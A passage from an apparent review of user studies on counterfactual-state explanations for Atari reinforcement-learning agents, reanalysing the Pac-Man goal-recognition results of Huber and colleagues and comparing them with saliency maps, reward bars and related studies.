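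The menus were introduced after pilot studies in which people's free-text requests were often too vague for the system to use. One participant asked for clips in which the frog in a game "takes time before jumping on a log". An expert still has to define the menu options, so the tool works best when someone has already thought of the relevant feature. For the masked ship, an expert would have to include the ship's position as an option.

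### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No published study appears to have repeated the Space Invaders task with new participants. Huber and colleagues used the same two agents, but only to compare images and computational measures, so nobody has tested with people whether their method works as well for this task.

They also consider the task too easy to show that counterfactual states are useful more generally, because a viewer only has to notice which object never changes and doesn't need to understand how the other objects affect the agent's choice. They think hiding part of the screen is a less natural way to create different agents than changing the reward.

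In the closest later studies, people diagnosed other kinds of problem. In the study that used images generated by a reverse world model, participants got much better at finding what someone had changed in the environment, but the fault was not meant to come from the agents. For *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether counterfactual sequences of actions helped non-experts identify and correct an agent's failures. The comparison group learned which actions had caused the failure but saw no alternatives.

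Participants who saw ACTER's counterfactual explanations chose the correct action in 42.59% of test cases, compared with 42.22% for those who saw a simpler explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the counterfactuals did not help. This is compatible with the Space Invaders result, because ACTER changes actions rather than images, and the simpler explanation was already useful. But this is the only later test of counterfactuals for diagnosing an agent's own failures, so the lack of benefit makes it more important to replicate the original experiment.

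## Can people tell what an agent is pursuing? The Pac-Man experiment

In the Space Invaders experiment, people could find the flaw by noticing which object never changed. An agent with the wrong aim gives no such clue, because it sees the whole screen and may react to everything on it. For this harder test, Huber and colleagues used the blue-ghost, power-pill and fear-ghost agents from their image tests. All three see the whole screen, but they learned from different rewards: the normal score, power pills alone, and survival. Participants had to work out what each agent was pursuing.

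To tell what an agent is pursuing, people need to know why objects matter to it, not just which ones do. Ghosts matter to both the blue-ghost agent and the fear-ghost agent, but for opposite reasons. Suppose Pac-Man is moving left along a corridor and the counterfactual action is to turn around. If the altered image has a blue ghost on the right, the agent probably hunts ghosts. If it has an ordinary ghost on the left, the agent probably flees from them. The viewer has to notice the ghost's colour and position and relate both to the direction of travel.

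This kind of reasoning depends on the objects that changed, so low validity matters more here than in the search for a blind spot. In earlier tests, these agents chose the intended action for roughly half of GANterfactual-RL's images and a quarter of CSE's. Those tests used different screens from the ones participants saw, so the rates for the participants' screens may have been different.

### Two tasks for three groups

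Huber and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data. They predicted that GANterfactual-RL would help people more than either CSE or no explanation. They also predicted that CSE would do worse than no explanation, because so many of its images fail to change the agent's action.

They recruited 90 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 30 for each of three groups. They had calculated that they needed 28 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. Participants read the rules of the game, played it and had to pass a quiz. The two groups shown counterfactual states also received a tutorial and a quiz about them.

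For each agent, all participants saw the same five still images and the action the agent took in each. The control group saw nothing else. The other two groups could move a slider to turn each image into a counterfactual state, generated by CSE for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other. The researchers cropped the images to hide the score and remaining lives.

In the understanding task, participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. The options were Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. For each of the three agents, participants earned one point if they chose the object its reward was based on and no other, for a maximum of three points. Also choosing Pac-Man did not affect the score, because all three agents rely on its position.

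The scoring was strict. A participant who picked both blue ghosts and power pills for the blue-ghost agent got no points, even though that agent has to eat a power pill before it can eat any ghosts. A participant who picked one object at random, excluding Pac-Man, would average 0.2 points per agent, or 0.6 in total.

In the choosing task, participants saw the agents in pairs, along with the same images and their own earlier descriptions. For each pair, they chose which agent should play on their behalf to earn more points and which to survive longer. The researchers dropped one of the six questions because the blue-ghost and power-pill agents survived for almost equally long, so the maximum score was five and guessing would average 2.5.

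### Better understanding, but no better choices

The average understanding score was 0.80 in the control group, 1.18 with CSE and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The table shows the p-values for each prediction. All the tests are one-tailed, so a low value supports the prediction and a value near 1 means the result was in the opposite direction.

| Prediction | Understanding | Choosing agents | Satisfaction after understanding task | Satisfaction after choosing task |
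|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL above control | 0.001 | 0.852 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| GANterfactual-RL above CSE | 0.038 | 0.876 | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| Control above CSE | 0.953 | 0.536 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Huber and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the members of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. From its statistic $U$ and the group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, one can calculate an effect size,

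$$r = 1 - \frac{2U}{n_1 n_2}.$$

Comparing the GANterfactual-RL group with the control group gives $U$ = 181 and $r$ of about 0.48. This means a randomly chosen person who saw GANterfactual-RL's images would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 74% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Against the CSE group, $U$ is 232 and $r$ is 0.28, which corresponds to 64%.

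The advantage over the control group (p = 0.001) is fairly solid, but the advantage over CSE (p = 0.038) is less certain. The researchers tested three predictions about understanding, and a common correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which only the comparison with the control group meets.

The special rule for Pac-Man may account for some of the differences. Picking Pac-Man used up one of the two choices, so a person couldn't also pick a second object and lose the point. Huber and colleagues report that the groups' rates of picking Pac-Man differed in much the same way as their scores. Some people in the control group may therefore have recognised the right object but lost the point by adding another. But the rule can't explain the whole result, since a person who always picked Pac-Man and guessed the other object would average only 0.60.

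The control group also had less information than an ordinary tester would. No participants watched the agents play, and a short video might have revealed the fear-ghost agent's aim without any counterfactual states. The other two groups received an extra tutorial and quiz, which could have helped them. The comparison between CSE and GANterfactual-RL avoids this problem because both groups had the same training and display.

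### The prediction about CSE

Huber and colleagues expected CSE's images to mislead people, but the group that saw them scored higher than the control group. They conclude that even CSE's counterfactual states gave people a better understanding than no explanation, but the data don't fully support this.

The experiment tested the prediction that the control group would do better than the CSE group. The p-value of 0.953 means that, if the images made no difference, a result at least as favourable to the control group would occur about 95% of the time, so the data don't support that prediction. The p-value for the opposite prediction would be about 0.047, but nobody had made that prediction in advance. Accepting a significant result in either direction gives two chances of a false alarm, so the smaller p-value should be doubled to about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

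So CSE may have helped, and the 0.38-point difference is large enough to justify another study designed to test for it. This study is evidence only against the idea that CSE's images badly misled people on this task.

The same reasoning supports a firmer conclusion about satisfaction. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction after the understanding task was 3.77 in the control group and 3.20 in the CSE group. After the choosing task, the averages were 3.75 and 3.14. Huber and colleagues had expected GANterfactual-RL to raise satisfaction and report only that it didn't. But their one-sided p-value of 0.996 for the understanding task corresponds to a two-sided value of about 0.008, so people who saw GANterfactual-RL's images were probably less satisfied than the control group too. For the choosing task, the two-sided value is about 0.07.

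The two methods did not differ significantly in satisfaction. The p-value is 0.334 in the conference version by Huber and colleagues and 0.934 in the author version, which the table uses.

Participants in both counterfactual groups complained about artefacts, and one wrote that the images "would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts". Huber and colleagues also suspect that interpreting the images took extra effort. The control group was more satisfied, possibly also because five plain screenshots gave people little reason to doubt their first impression.

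### The missing participants

Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual state for any of the agents, wrote nonsensical answers or finished much faster than average. This left all 30 people in the control group, 28 in the CSE group and 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group, five short of the target. The paper doesn't report how many people they excluded for each reason.

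The control group saw no counterfactual states, so the first rule, which removed people who ignored them, could only affect the other two groups. If the people it removed were careless, the groups with explanations were left with a larger share of careful participants. The averages imply totals of about 24, 33 and 38 points, which allow an estimate of the results with everyone included.

| Assumption about the excluded people | Control | CSE | GANterfactual-RL |
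|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Each scored 0.80, like the control average | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Each scored 0 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.27 |

GANterfactual-RL stays well ahead of the control group even under the harshest assumption about the seven missing people. Under that assumption, its lead over CSE shrinks from 0.47 to 0.17 points, so that result depends much more on how the missing people would have scored.

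The remaining groups also differed in their share of women, which was 40% in the control group, 32% with CSE and 26% with GANterfactual-RL. Attitudes towards AI were most positive in the GANterfactual-RL group and least positive in the control group. Neither difference obviously affects how well people read a Pac-Man screen, and the groups had similar experience with AI and with the game. But attitudes towards AI were in the same order as the understanding scores, so they could have contributed to the differences in scores if more enthusiastic people tried harder. The groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks, which is weak evidence against this.

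### Why understanding did not help people choose

Huber and colleagues attribute the lack of better choices to participants' knowledge of the game. To choose well, people must know what an agent is pursuing and how many points that brings. How long an agent survives is a misleading guide to its score, as the agents' averages over 50 games show, but many assume that longer survival means more points. In Pac-Man, a normal pill is worth 10 points and a power pill 50, but the ghosts eaten after a power pill are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600.

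| Agent | Points | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 2,035.6 | 708 |
| Power-pill | 1,488.0 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | 944.4 | 6,490 |

The fear-ghost agent survived about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent and earned less than half as many points.

A participant might correctly identify all three agents' aims but believe that survival brings points. They would correctly choose the fear-ghost agent for survival in both of its pairs, but wrongly choose it for points in both. They could answer either way on the last question, whether the blue-ghost or the power-pill agent earns more points. Their expected score would be 2.5 out of 5, the same as for guessing, so among people with this belief, the choosing task can't distinguish perfect understanding of the aims from none.

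A short table of what each object is worth might not have corrected the belief, since people also have to judge how often an agent succeeds. They can't tell that from knowing the agent's aim or from seeing a few still images.

Counterfactual states may also do little to help people choose. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the GANterfactual-RL group seems to have done slightly worse than both other groups. Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar result with their dragon game, where people's predictions were fairly good but their choices were close to chance.

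### Saliency maps and reward bars

Huber and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies that also asked people about Pac-Man agents' strategies. They report that participants reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50% with GANterfactual-RL and 60% with the reward bars of reward decomposition. But the GANterfactual-RL score was 1.65 out of 3, which is 55%, so the gap to reward decomposition is five percentage points, not ten. The three studies also used different agents, tasks and scoring rules, so the percentages are not a valid ranking of the methods.

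In the saliency study, Huber, Weitz and André (2021) showed 133 people video clips of three agents. Participants chose up to three objects they thought were important and lost points for wrong choices. For the power-pill agent, two of the six objects added a point each and the other four subtracted one each, so a random choice lost a third of a point on average. In the counterfactual study, the lowest score for a wrong answer was zero, so a given percentage was easier to reach.

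Comparing each explanation with the control group in its own study is more informative. When an algorithm chose the most important moments for the clips, people scored an average of 2.50 without saliency maps and 2.55 with them (p = 0.514). When the clips were chosen at random, they averaged 1.50 without maps and 0.73 with them. The choice of moments therefore mattered far more than the maps. Seeing the important moments also helped people choose between agents. Without saliency maps, people who saw those moments picked the higher-scoring agent in an average of 2.1 of 3 comparisons, compared with 1.63 for people who saw random moments (p = 0.014).

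The saliency maps may have helped people describe in their own words how an agent used the objects. Among people shown clips of important moments, the average score for these descriptions was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest that saliency maps reveal what an agent attends to and well-chosen scenes reveal what it is trying to achieve. Counterfactual states might do some of both, since they show an object and the change in behaviour that goes with it. But no study has compared them with saliency maps on the same agents and task.

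The figure for reward decomposition comes from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). Its 159 Pac-Man participants saw two types of reward at a time and decided which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The reward bars clearly helped (p < 0.001), but they show the agent's expected reward for each type in the question, so participants could almost read the answer from them. Septon and colleagues wonder whether the bars suited the task too well.

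Even so, the bars failed for one important comparison. Only 31% of people who saw them with well-chosen moments, and 20% with randomly chosen moments, recognised that the blue-ghost agent prioritised blue ghosts over normal pills. The agent's predicted rewards for the two were similar, so their bars were nearly the same height. The bars also don't work with an ordinary agent that has already been trained, whereas GANterfactual-RL does.

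### Recognising a wrong goal

In a newer study, Towers and colleagues asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Each agent had learned to eat dots, to eat power pills and then ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each question showed one moment of the game with an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal |
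|---|---|
| Video of the agent continuing from a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Of the agents in these studies, the one that tries to die comes closest to having an obviously wrong goal. Even with the video, people identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers. In 21, they thought it was trying to survive. People did slightly better with the reward forecast, getting about half of the answers right, because this was the only agent whose forecast rewards were negative. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

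People often didn't notice that they were guessing. Of the 48 answers they gave with the highest confidence after reading a description of the next action, 20.8% were correct. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, where more confident answers were more often correct over most of the scale.

In the study by Towers and colleagues, explanations that showed what lay ahead did better than those that covered only the next action. This is a concern for counterfactual states, which also explain one action at a time. But the study didn't test counterfactual states, and its participants judged one moment at a time, while participants in the study by Huber and colleagues saw five moments for each agent. A fair test would give one group counterfactual states and another group videos of the same agents.

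It would also need agents whose wrong goals are harder to detect by other means. Anyone who wants points could reject the fear-ghost agent on its low score alone, and an agent that tries to die would fail any ordinary test. The CoinRun agents that ran for the end of the level instead of the coin are a better example, because they did well until the coin moved. No published study appears to have tested whether counterfactual states help people recognise an agent like that.

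Other work asks people to correct a wrong goal instead of finding it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether people give a real robot arm more useful demonstrations of carrying a mug when an explanation names the features that the robot's learned reward leaves unclear. Participants know all four objectives from the start: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. Unlike the Pac-Man participants, they don't have to discover the gap in the reward from the robot's behaviour, because the explanation identifies it.
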